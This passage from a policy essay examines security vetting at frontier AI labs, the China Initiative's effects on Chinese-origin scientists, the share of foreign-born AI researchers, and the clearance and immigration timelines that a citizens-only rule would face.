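AI companies have recently spent much more on their own security. According to a Financial Times report of November 24, summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Its head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. The company closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms separate from those open to visitors.

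Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" jobs. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Constantin mentions no duty to report private travel at any of the three companies. None of them has published how many employees its monitoring has flagged, or how many of those had done anything wrong, so outsiders cannot replace the numbers in the example above with real ones.

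OpenAI's measures are partly a response to old weaknesses. AsiaOne reported that, according to five people familiar with the company's practices, employees had warned its leaders about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The employees believed that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Anyone with access to the main codebase could read about many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separate under strict controls, and that the main codebase does not contain model weights. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

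Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His complaint resembles Aschenbrenner's point about competition and is a reason to doubt that voluntary measures will last. The reassignment of the engineers is some evidence against him, since a company that cared only about speed would not have moved them. They will also probably do more good than a new travel form. Each project that OpenAI closes to people who don't need it reduces both what a disloyal employee can take and the number of people worth vetting.

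Companies' own detection has changed a great deal in a few years. Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's theft, and a travel-reporting rule in 2022 might have exposed it more than a year sooner. OpenAI found the recording device in about two days, so a report could have saved little time. But a company that searches its executive conference rooms may be slower to notice someone who leaves with research methods in his head, and a record of contacts and trips could help more in that case.

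Governments could provide intelligence that companies cannot produce themselves about which foreign services are recruiting and whom they have approached. But the agencies may not have enough of it. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony supports spending more on counterintelligence, but it is a weaker argument for letting the agencies make hiring decisions, because they would be judging AI researchers with the same incomplete knowledge.

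Anthropic described two further threats in the filing for its share offering. People have applied for jobs there under false identities, and it expects more to do so. An ordinary background check is clearly worth its cost here, because an investigator can confirm that an applicant exists, attended the university on the resume and is the person who came to the interview. The company also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Its monitoring would detect such an employee only once she did something unusual. Until then she may be the only person at the company who knows about the pressure, and she will report it only if she trusts her employer to protect her job.

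## How the China Initiative affected scientists of Chinese origin

No AI company has published evidence on whether vetting makes its employees more or less willing to report trouble. The closest evidence comes from American universities, where the government began looking much harder at scientists' ties to China in 2018. From November 2018 until February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage. Researchers have since studied its chilling effect, meaning the lawful activity scientists gave up for fear of suspicion or punishment.

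### From trade secrets to disclosure forms

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the program to protect companies, defense secrets and universities, according to *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022). Prosecutors charged some defendants with stealing trade secrets or hacking, and others with breaking export law or lying on visa applications. They accused professors mostly of fraud or false statements, alleging that they had hidden Chinese jobs and funding from the agencies that paid for their research.

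*The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), published in MIT Technology Review, counted 77 China Initiative cases against about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by December 2021. The conviction rate was low partly because many cases were still open and some defendants were hackers in China, beyond the reach of American courts. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets.

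Thorp, the editor of the Science journals, saw very little evidence that anyone had passed real trade secrets to China. His verdict fits the university cases better than the program as a whole. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet-engine technology. Xu met one of his targets, a GE Aviation engineer, after a Chinese university invited the engineer to give a talk. Travel reporting is meant to alert employers to this kind of trip.

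Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became the best known. FBI agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of concealing Chinese affiliations when he applied for an Energy Department grant. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later, prosecutors dropped every charge, reportedly after Energy Department officials told them that he had not been required to list those affiliations.

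Some of the other academic cases also failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021, after a 21-month FBI investigation and a trial. In 2024, an appeals court overturned the last conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas because it found no proof that the omission on his disclosure form could have affected any decision about his grants. But a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese origin, of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment program.

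When the Justice Department ended the program in February 2022, Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division, said he had found no sign that bias had driven the program's cases. He conceded that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, investigated a larger number of scientists. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and the agency then contacted them about individual grant holders. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cases made public by July 2021 involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions. Nine in ten of these cases concerned money or activities in China. Some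 scientists lost their grants or their jobs, but few faced criminal charges.

### What professors said they might do

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) analyzes a survey of 1,304 university researchers of Chinese origin, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, as the program was ending. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the United States. Forty-two percent were afraid of conducting research, and 45 percent of those who had ever held a federal grant had considered not applying for more.

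The survey's widely repeated figure of 72 percent who did not feel safe as researchers combines 51 percent who felt unsafe with 21 percent who were unsure.

The sample probably makes the fear look more common than it was. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations, and the response rate is unknown. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that scientists affected by the program were more likely to reply, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose. Two earlier surveys with different samples found similar levels of fear, but in one of them, conducted at five universities, about a third of respondents had thought about moving to Asia, compared with almost half in the forum's survey.

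The China Initiative was one of several things that frightened these researchers. As reasons for feeling unsafe, 67 percent chose government investigations and 65 percent chose anti-Asian violence. In the previous year, 83 percent had been insulted outside work, and those who had were more likely to think of leaving. Xie and colleagues found that fear of doing research still predicted thoughts of leaving after accounting for the insults. But the survey was taken only once, so it cannot show how the same people felt before 2018.

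### How many left

Xie and colleagues used a database of scientific papers to track actual departures. They selected authors with common Chinese surnames whose first paper listed an American address, and counted them as leaving in the year they began to publish with a Chinese address and no American one. The method misses anyone who changed their surname, moved to a third country or stopped publishing.

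| Field | Left in 2014 | Left in 2018 | Left in 2021 | Yearly growth, 2014–2018 | Yearly growth, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 138 | 196 | 298 | 9% | 15% |
| Mathematics and physical science | 239 | 416 | 639 | 15% | 15% |
| Life science | 280 | 393 | 478 | 9% | 7% |
| Social sciences and others | 34 | 57 | 75 | 14% | 10% |
| All fields | 691 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 11% | 12% |

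Xie and colleagues write that growth in departures sped up after 2018. The annual increase did rise, from about 93 scientists before 2018 to about 143 afterward, but the percentage growth rate barely changed. If departures had kept growing at the earlier percentage rate, about 3,960 scientists would have left between 2019 and 2021, and 3,878 actually left.

The apparent jump in departures of engineers and computer scientists, whose fields are closest to AI, depends on the starting year. With 2013 instead of 2014 as the starting year, their departures grew by 15 percent a year both before and after the China Initiative began.

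Despite these figures, the program may still have driven some scientists away. The pandemic made it very hard to enter China in 2020 and 2021, so departures might have fallen below the trend without the program. China had also been offering returning scientists money, prestige and capable assistants for years, which could explain much of the growth in both periods. Xie and colleagues stress that those who left were a very small share of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States.

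Even a small number of departures can include important researchers. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision center at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China and later became dean of Peking University's AI institute. An article that circulated on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him home. The article is evidence of how some people in China saw the China Initiative, but it does not establish why Zhu left.

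Xie and colleagues cite a 17 percent decline in applications to the National Science Foundation between 2011 and 2020, and a 28 percent decline among Asian American scientists. The steeper decline among Asian American scientists fits what professors said about avoiding grants, but it is harder to interpret because the period starts seven years before the China Initiative.

### Research that others cited less

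Jia and colleagues tested whether the NIH investigations reduced the output of medical and life scientists who stayed in research. They compared 35,140 senior scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all worked outside China. If the investigations did reduce output, the first group's output should have fallen relative to the second's after 2018.

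Jia and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change from the other's. Citations fell for both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, where small differences are roughly percentages, average citations fell by 0.96 for scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 0.87 for the rest. The difference of 0.09 suggests a loss of about 9 percent. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues estimated the loss at 10.5 percent. The number of medical and biological papers fell by only about 2 percent.

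These scientists wrote almost as much as before, but other researchers cited their work less. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the work was worse or whether others had become reluctant to cite it. A newer study, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. It found that scientists in China sharply reduced their citations of American research in these years, so an American with Chinese co-authors could lose citations without doing worse work.

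The pandemic could also explain the gap, since it may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. Jia and colleagues respond that the gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and that leaving out papers about COVID-19 made no difference. The timing supports their case but is not conclusive, because papers published in 2019 collected many of their citations during the pandemic. Stronger evidence is that the losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and in fields with more Chinese co-authors, a pattern that the pandemic alone would not obviously produce.

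The 214 scientists in the known NIH cases equal 0.6 percent of the group with Chinese co-authors, too few to explain the group's average loss of citations. Losses were about as large at universities with no publicly reported investigation as at those with one. Scientists with and without Asian surnames lost roughly equal shares of their citations, although those with Asian surnames lost more on work that NIH had funded. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom said they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with China. Some feared that a reporting mistake would bring intense scrutiny. Only two of the 12 had lost funding in an investigation.

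Flynn and colleagues also measured the effect on students. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American PhD program, and those who came became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The change predates the pandemic, but stricter visa rules for some Chinese graduate students, introduced in 2018, might explain part of it. Students who never arrive could matter more to an employer that recruits new PhDs than professors who leave, and a count of departures would not include those students.

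Jia and colleagues found that the fields with the largest citation losses also grew more slowly in both countries, and that the relationship was steeper for China. Someone who favors strict controls could argue from this that China lost as well. However, the finding is only a correlation between fields and does not show that the investigations stopped any theft.

### Would engineers react like professors?

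The loss of 10 percent probably does not carry over to AI companies. Professors lost colleagues, students and equipment in China, whereas a frontier AI company already keeps its best methods away from Chinese laboratories and has little such collaboration to lose. Its losses would take other forms, which citation databases do not record. An engineer might turn down a job with access to model weights, skip a conference, or stop asking an old classmate for advice.

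The spread of fear beyond the people under investigation should worry AI companies more. If one company suspended a few Chinese-born engineers over their travel reports, engineers at its competitors would hear about it within days.

Professors had more to fear from a mistake than company staff would. They faced prison over forms whose meaning even officials disputed, and prosecutors often applied the rules to forms filled in years before. An engineer under a company's travel rule would know her duties in advance, and the usual penalty would be losing her access or her job. Lying on a purely internal form is not ordinarily a federal crime, though it could be if the company collected the form for a government program.

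AI staff also earn far more than professors, which gives them a strong reason to accept reporting requirements but makes it easier to leave. An engineer with several million dollars in shares can afford to resign, and a Chinese company that wants her may match her salary. Professors are tied to a laboratory and often to tenure, so many who were afraid may have stayed because moving was too difficult. In the survey, junior faculty were more likely than full professors to consider moving abroad, and AI companies employ many young researchers.

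Defenders of vetting reply that clear rules would reduce fear, because much of it came from not knowing what the government wanted. The survey gives them some support. It found that 84 percent of the 445 respondents who planned to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, a fear that better forms could partly relieve. The forum's director made a similar point when the NIH acknowledged in 2024 that its investigations had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers. According to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on the politics of health research, she said that written policies increase transparency and help reduce racial bias.

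Clear rules would do less to reassure the 66 percent of the same group who worried that working with Chinese colleagues would itself make them suspects. They understood the form but feared how someone would interpret a truthful answer. Federal agencies have since standardized their disclosure forms under NSPM-33, but none of these studies measures whether professors became less afraid afterward.

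Critics answer that investigators can later use a report against the person who filed it. Suppose an engineer reports her Lunar New Year visit to Chengdu every year for ten years. In the sixth report, she leaves out a dinner with a former classmate because she does not think of it as a contact. The classmate later joins a military laboratory, and an investigator finds a photograph of the dinner. Without her reports, he would have only an old photograph of two friends, but the omission makes it look as if she concealed a contact, and the other reports give him nine more trips to examine.

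Prosecutors built many of their cases against the professors in a similar way, on gaps between a disclosure form and a résumé or an email. Defenders of reporting rules can fairly say that the same record would protect an engineer who had reported the dinner. But an innocent person who forgot to report it would lose that protection, and over ten years even careful people forget things.

Among respondents who felt unsafe or unsure, 31 percent worried that others might report their words or actions to the American or Chinese government. The clearance rules in SEAD 3 require colleagues to report on one another, so an AI company that copied these rules in full would give its Chinese-born staff a new reason to worry about this, however clearly it wrote them.

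To answer the critics, a company could let employees correct an honest omission without penalty, use the reports only for decisions about access, and delete them after a few years. These promises would not bind the government, which could still subpoena any reports the company had not yet deleted. Only Congress could limit how prosecutors use the reports.

### Attempts to revive the program

Efforts in Congress to revive the China Initiative had not succeeded by early December 2026. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report included an instruction for the Justice Department to restore the program's policies (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). More than 1,000 professors, scientists and other supporters of higher education opposed the plan (Chemistry World, *Bid to resurrect US government's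 controversial 'China Initiative' fails*). Lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, before the final vote.

A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), is still pending. It would create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, in the Justice Department for six years. Its targets would include "nontraditional collectors", people who are not professional spies but gather sensitive technology for a foreign government. The bill lists researchers in laboratories, universities and the defense industry as examples. It would require yearly progress reports to Congress, but not a count of people officials had investigated and cleared.

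The House passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it never became law. The Judiciary Committee approved the new version 14 to 9, according to Capitol Releases' *Gooden Bill Targeting CCP Espionage, IP Theft Advances to House Floor*, and sent it to the full House in June 2026. Its sponsor, Lance Gooden of Texas, says it would end years of Chinese theft. The House had not voted on it by September. Like Senator Hawley's bill, it will lapse in January 2027 if it does not pass.

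Prosecutors can pursue theft without a special program. Two years after the China Initiative ended, they charged former Google engineer Linwei Ding with stealing trade secrets. Their evidence of theft was much stronger than the incomplete grant forms cited in some China Initiative cases.

Investigations of researchers have also continued without the China Initiative name. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, said in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of scientists with links to China (Seth, *'China Initiative 2.0'*, 2026). Agents had searched some of his clients' homes and stopped other clients at the border, though most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher gave no total, and his experience may not reflect the overall trend because defense lawyers mainly meet people who are already in legal trouble.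 In October the Pentagon announced that its security audits of major universities had led to the end of more than 80 research collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

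## How many AI researchers could be cleared, and how many might leave

No frontier AI company publishes how many of its researchers are American citizens. How much a clearance rule would disrupt these companies depends largely on that number, because an ordinary US clearance is open only to citizens. People on both sides of the debate instead use figures for researchers who were born or educated abroad, many of whom are American citizens.

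A researcher who was born in Wuhan, studied at Stanford and became a US citizen in 2015 is foreign-born but can hold a clearance. A Canadian who came to Berkeley at 18 and now has a work visa cannot hold one, even though all his degrees are American. An Ohioan with a master's degree from Oxford counts as foreign-educated in some studies but has always been a US citizen.

### Where the familiar percentages come from

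Just Security and many others cite a finding that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. The finding comes from *Voices of Innovation*, by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET listed the 100 researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that combines the two. Many researchers appeared on more than one list, so the three lists contained 217 different people.

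CSET classified about 150 of the 217 as "foreign-born or foreign-educated", meaning they were born abroad or had a foreign high school education or university degree. Fifty came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan. CSET had no data on citizenship or visas. About three-quarters of the whole group worked mainly at universities, and most were late in their careers or retired, so many of the immigrants among them have had decades to become citizens. The finding is therefore a poor guide to the staff of a company that hires people straight from their doctorates.

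The other common source is a series of studies of authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from a think tank that has since closed, grouped authors at the 2022 conference by the country where they earned their undergraduate degree. For 47 percent, that country was China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 percent of the authors at American institutions had first degrees from China. About 37 percent had American ones.

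Where a researcher earned an undergraduate degree is only a rough guide to their origin, and it is even less reliable for citizenship. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but counting by undergraduate degree makes him American because he went to Berkeley. MacroPolo itself calls 42 percent of the researchers in its data "foreign nationals" working abroad, although it recorded where they studied, not their citizenship.

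Some figures attributed to MacroPolo are too unreliable to use. Just Security reports that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. The same number appears on a website presented as version 3.0 of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*. That website also says the share who stayed in China fell from 16 percent in 2019 to 11 percent, but MacroPolo's original data put the 2019 share at 37 percent. Another article on the website, *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, is dated June 2020 but describes papers from a conference held in December 2024.

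*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, September 2026), covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. Among those working in the United States, the share with first degrees from Chinese universities had risen by another 4 percentage points since 2022.

### What is known about non-citizens

There is little evidence on citizenship itself. Non-citizens earn most American doctorates in AI-related fields, according to Lawfare, and frontier companies recruit heavily from those programs. But CSET cites a finding that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top AI doctoral programs planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship once eligible.

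The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* identified 1,043 AI workers on H-1B visas in fiscal year 2024 data, most of them by job title. This number is hard to convert into a share of the workforce because the group collected estimates of American AI employment ranging from about 40,000 to 285,000 jobs, depending on who counts as an AI worker. The H-1B data also leave out people on other visas, such as recent graduates working on student visas and researchers on O-1 visas for extraordinary ability.

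Only fragmentary data is available for individual companies, such as Anthropic's 219 H-1B approvals. When Meta named 11 researchers for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, all were immigrants and seven had been born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). These figures do not show how many of the 11 were already citizens.

### A research staff of 1,000

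A hypothetical company shows how much the definitions matter. Suppose it has 1,000 research staff in the United States: 360 citizens by birth, 200 naturalized citizens, 200 green card holders and 240 people on visas. The foreign-born share of 64 percent is slightly below the roughly 70 percent that Lawfare gives for college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley. The split among the foreign-born is a guess. The last two rows of the table assume that the 50 people with the most sensitive access have the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else.

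| Rule | Staff covered | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens only, all research staff | 1,000 | 560 | 440 |
| Citizens and green card holders, all research staff | 1,000 | 760 | 240 |
| Citizens only, most sensitive access | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| Citizens and green card holders, most sensitive access | 50 | 38 | 12 |

Counting every foreign-born researcher as ineligible would put the number excluded by the citizens-only rule at 640, which is 200 too many. The guess about naturalization affects the estimate just as much. If 400 of the foreign-born staff had become citizens instead of 200, the rule would exclude 240 people, and if only 100 had, it would exclude 540.

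Eligible researchers can still end up without a clearance. If 5 percent of citizens by birth and 20 percent of naturalized citizens were refused, gave up during the investigation or declined to apply, the company would have about 500 cleared researchers, half its staff. The higher rate for naturalized citizens is another guess, but adjudicators do give more weight to close relatives in countries such as China.

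Admitting green card holders would make another 200 people eligible. The government could not give them ordinary clearances under the current rules, so it would have to change those rules or create a separate kind of approval. Export law already treats green card holders much as it treats citizens.

Limiting the rule to 50 people makes the largest difference. The company would have to move 22 researchers to other work, which would be painful if one of them designed the training run but would not threaten the company. The other 950 would keep their jobs whatever their citizenship. These figures assume that the rule continues to cover only 50 people, which is unlikely if it also has to protect training methods.

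In Britain, where vetting depends mainly on residence, a clearance rule would exclude recent arrivals more than foreigners as such.

### Waiting for a clearance, and for citizenship

A citizen with a sponsor waits months for a clearance. In late 2024, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases for defense contractors' employees took about eight months on average, and Secret cases took between four and five. The government has reduced its backlog since then, so a simple case may now be quicker, but a researcher with parents in Chengdu and classmates in three other countries would have a more complicated case. An interim clearance can shorten the wait, but an applicant with many foreign ties is less likely to get one.

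Non-citizens wait years for a green card, and the length of the wait depends on where they were born, whatever passport they hold now. Congress limits the number of employment-based green cards each year, and in general no country's natives may receive more than 7 percent of them. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai waits in the queue for people born in China, though he can join a shorter queue if his spouse was born in a country that has one.

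The table uses the State Department's Visa Bulletin for January 2026, which lists the filing dates that have reached the front of each queue. EB-1 is for outstanding researchers and people of extraordinary ability, and EB-2 is mainly for people with advanced degrees. The last column adds the five years that most permanent residents must wait before they can become citizens.

| Country of birth | EB-1 queue | EB-2 queue | Queue plus five years |
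|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including Canada and Britain | None | Almost 2 years | 5 to 7 years |
| China | About 3 years | More than 4 years | 8 to more than 9 years |
| India | About 3 years | More than 12 years | 8 to more than 17 years |

These times leave out months of paperwork at each stage. They also show only how long the people now at the front of each queue have waited. Someone who joins now may wait much longer, especially an Indian applicant in the EB-2 category.

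A Chinese-born researcher who applied in the faster category in 2026 might therefore get her green card around 2029, become a citizen in 2034 or 2035, and receive a clearance some months later. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, AGI arrives by about 2027, before any immigrant without a green card could qualify.

According to Rahman, the Trump administration has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labor certification program, which many employees need for a green card. After a judge blocked its $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions, the administration proposed a fee of $103,265 on some of them. It also wants to end the 60-day period in which visa workers may stay in the country after losing a job. That change would make vetting much more frightening for them, because an engineer on an H-1B who lost her job over a failed company check would have to leave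 the country at once, whereas an American could look for another employer.

### Did the best Chinese researchers stay?

Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the first MacroPolo study, went back to its data six years later to see who had left. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) explains that the original sample contained 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, exactly 100 of whom had undergraduate degrees from China and were working or studying at American institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang used LinkedIn and personal or academic websites to look up where those 100 people worked in 2025.

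Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to institutions in other countries. Among the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

This is good evidence against a mass return, since these were difficult years, with the China Initiative, pandemic travel bans and long visa delays. Some Chinese researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of their friends. Historically, around 90 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates had stayed, so the AI researchers behaved much as earlier generations had.

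The sample is small enough that, with 10 departures in 100, the true rate for similar researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by headquarters location, so someone who moved to an American company's laboratory in Beijing might still count as having stayed. The researchers in the study could keep doing their work, so the results cannot be used to predict what they would do if a clearance rule took that work away.

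The ten who went to China were unusually important. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download, and many American startups build on them. Losing one researcher like Yang could matter more to the United States than losing 20 ordinary ones.

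If 300 of the invented company's 1,000 researchers came from Chinese universities and left for China at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 30 would leave within six years without any new rule. If a vetting rule doubled that rate, about 30 more would leave in the same period. They would take what they had learned with them, and a confidentiality agreement signed in California is hard to enforce in China.

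A supporter of vetting has to weigh those 30 departures against the thefts the rule would prevent. At the rate used earlier to illustrate false alarms, five insiders among 5,000 employees, a company of this size would have one such insider. The rule might still be worth it, because a thief with the model weights can do more harm than a researcher who leaves with only what they remember. A rule that covered 50 people would be worth it more often, because far fewer would have a reason to leave.

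Nobody knows how much a clearance rule would increase departures. Researchers can also leave for another American company. Yao Shunyu moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025, and wrote that his objection to Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of his decision. The United States did not lose a researcher when he moved, but he would have had no similar company to go to if every frontier company had adopted the same policy.

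### The researchers who never arrive

A growing share of researchers with Chinese first degrees work in China. The share was 37 percent in the 2019 sample and, by Carnegie's count, 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. Over the same six years, China overtook the United States as a workplace for NeurIPS authors, employing 41 percent of them in 2025, compared with 34 percent in the United States.

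Small differences between these counts mean little. Carnegie puts the American share in 2022 at 46 percent, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 percent for the same conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* quotes another analysis of NeurIPS 2025, which found that half the researchers had begun their careers in China. Carnegie's figure is 57 percent. But a rise from 37 to 69 percent is far too large to be explained by differences in method.

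Ma and Yang suggest that China's booming industry now offers its graduates good jobs and that American visa rules have become stricter, but they cannot separate the effects of the two. The distinction matters because a vetting rule would add to the American restrictions without changing job prospects in China.

Ma and Yang calculate that the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in their 2025 sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. For every researcher of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. American employers can depend more on Chinese graduates even as a smaller share of them comes to the United States, because China trains so many more.

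The conference took place six months before the June 2026 order, so this count cannot show whether the order caused anyone to leave. It is also a poor measure of the most secretive teams, because companies that stop publishing no longer appear in conference data.

Rival employers are making serious offers. Just Security reports that China recruits researchers from abroad through its Qiming program and has also approached leading scientists with no ties to China. In December 2025, Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. He is not the Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic, though vetting by name alone could confuse the two. Prosecutors say the engineer arrested at OpenAI also received Saudi offers.

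Researchers who find American rules intolerable could move to countries other than China. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) lists South Korea, Europe and the United Kingdom among the places that attracted a growing share of top researchers between 2019 and 2022. Two Singaporean universities entered the top 20 institutions in Carnegie's latest ranking. If researchers left for one of these places, American companies would lose them without China gaining them.

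### The freedom to come and go

ITIF argues that the contest with China is close to zero-sum, because every Chinese-born researcher who works in the United States is one fewer for China. If that is right, recruiting is itself a security policy, and depriving China of a researcher's whole career may matter more than keeping one company's secrets from a spy.

Open countries have an advantage in recruiting AI researchers. A young researcher who moves abroad does not know whether her parents will fall ill, she will marry someone from home, or she will like living there. Moving is less risky if she can visit home when she wants and leave if things go badly. A country that makes it hard to leave may keep the researchers it has, but it gives foreigners a reason not to come. Requiring AI staff to get approval for travel would remove part of this advantage, and exit bans would remove most of it.

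In China, by contrast, some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports, The Information reported in March 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Such reports give an American or Indian engineer good reason to hesitate before accepting a job in Hangzhou.

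The contrast is weaker than it looks. China kept a growing share of its own graduates while these reports appeared, so the limits have not visibly driven people away, perhaps because they affect so few. Salaries, computing power and the quality of colleagues also explain why researchers prefer American companies, and nobody has measured how much the freedom to travel adds. An American rule that only required notice of a trip would probably drive few researchers away, since many engineers already tell their manager when they are going on holiday.

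Many foreign staff already lack full freedom to travel. A Chinese engineer whose visa stamp has expired must usually get a new one abroad before she can return, and she may wait in Chengdu for weeks or months while a consulate checks her background. IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) warns that growing immigration delays threaten the country's ability to keep such people. In a separate filing to the government, IFP proposed letting AI researchers renew their visas without leaving the United States. That would do more to help this engineer visit her parents freely than not having to report her trips.

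Easier visa renewal also fits well with IFP's call for government help screening personnel, because a country can check people carefully and still make it easy for those who pass to stay and travel.

### Faster citizenship or citizens first

After the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) set out the two sides of the argument about foreign staff in a Washington Post article, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, had called in April for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers, whom she described as a "national strategic asset". Palmer Luckey, who founded the defense company Anduril, and Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, want the industry to favor citizens.

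Under Mulligan's proposal, the 200 green card holders at the invented company could become citizens immediately, which would raise the number eligible for a clearance from 560 to 760 without any change to the clearance rules. New citizens would also have more reason to stay in the United States. Some Chinese researchers might refuse citizenship, though, because China does not recognize dual nationality. A Chinese researcher who became an American would lose her Chinese citizenship and need a visa to visit her parents in China, which would give the Chinese government a new way to put pressure on her.

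Citizenship also makes a person eligible for vetting but does not replace it. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Alfozan had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. With a faster path to citizenship, he might have become an American before OpenAI hired him, and even a citizens-only rule would not have excluded him. If the charges are true, catching him would have depended on the background investigation.

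Luckey and Maguire have a reasonable case for some jobs. Defense companies hire mostly citizens and permanent residents and still build advanced technology. Citizens can apply for a clearance now rather than in ten years, and export law doesn't restrict them at work. A company that trained more Americans for its most sensitive roles would be less exposed to another order like the one in June.

Applied to the whole industry, the policy would be much more demanding. If only about 37 percent of leading researchers at American institutions have American first degrees, companies would be competing for a much smaller group, and training more takes years. Naturalized citizens would enlarge that group, provided employers treated them as citizens. Dwoskin and colleagues also note that five of the six technology leaders to whom Trump gave national medals in October were immigrants, among them Elon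 Musk and Sergey Brin, who came to the United States as a child. Their careers show what immigration can bring over decades, but they are weak evidence about visa holders in sensitive jobs today.

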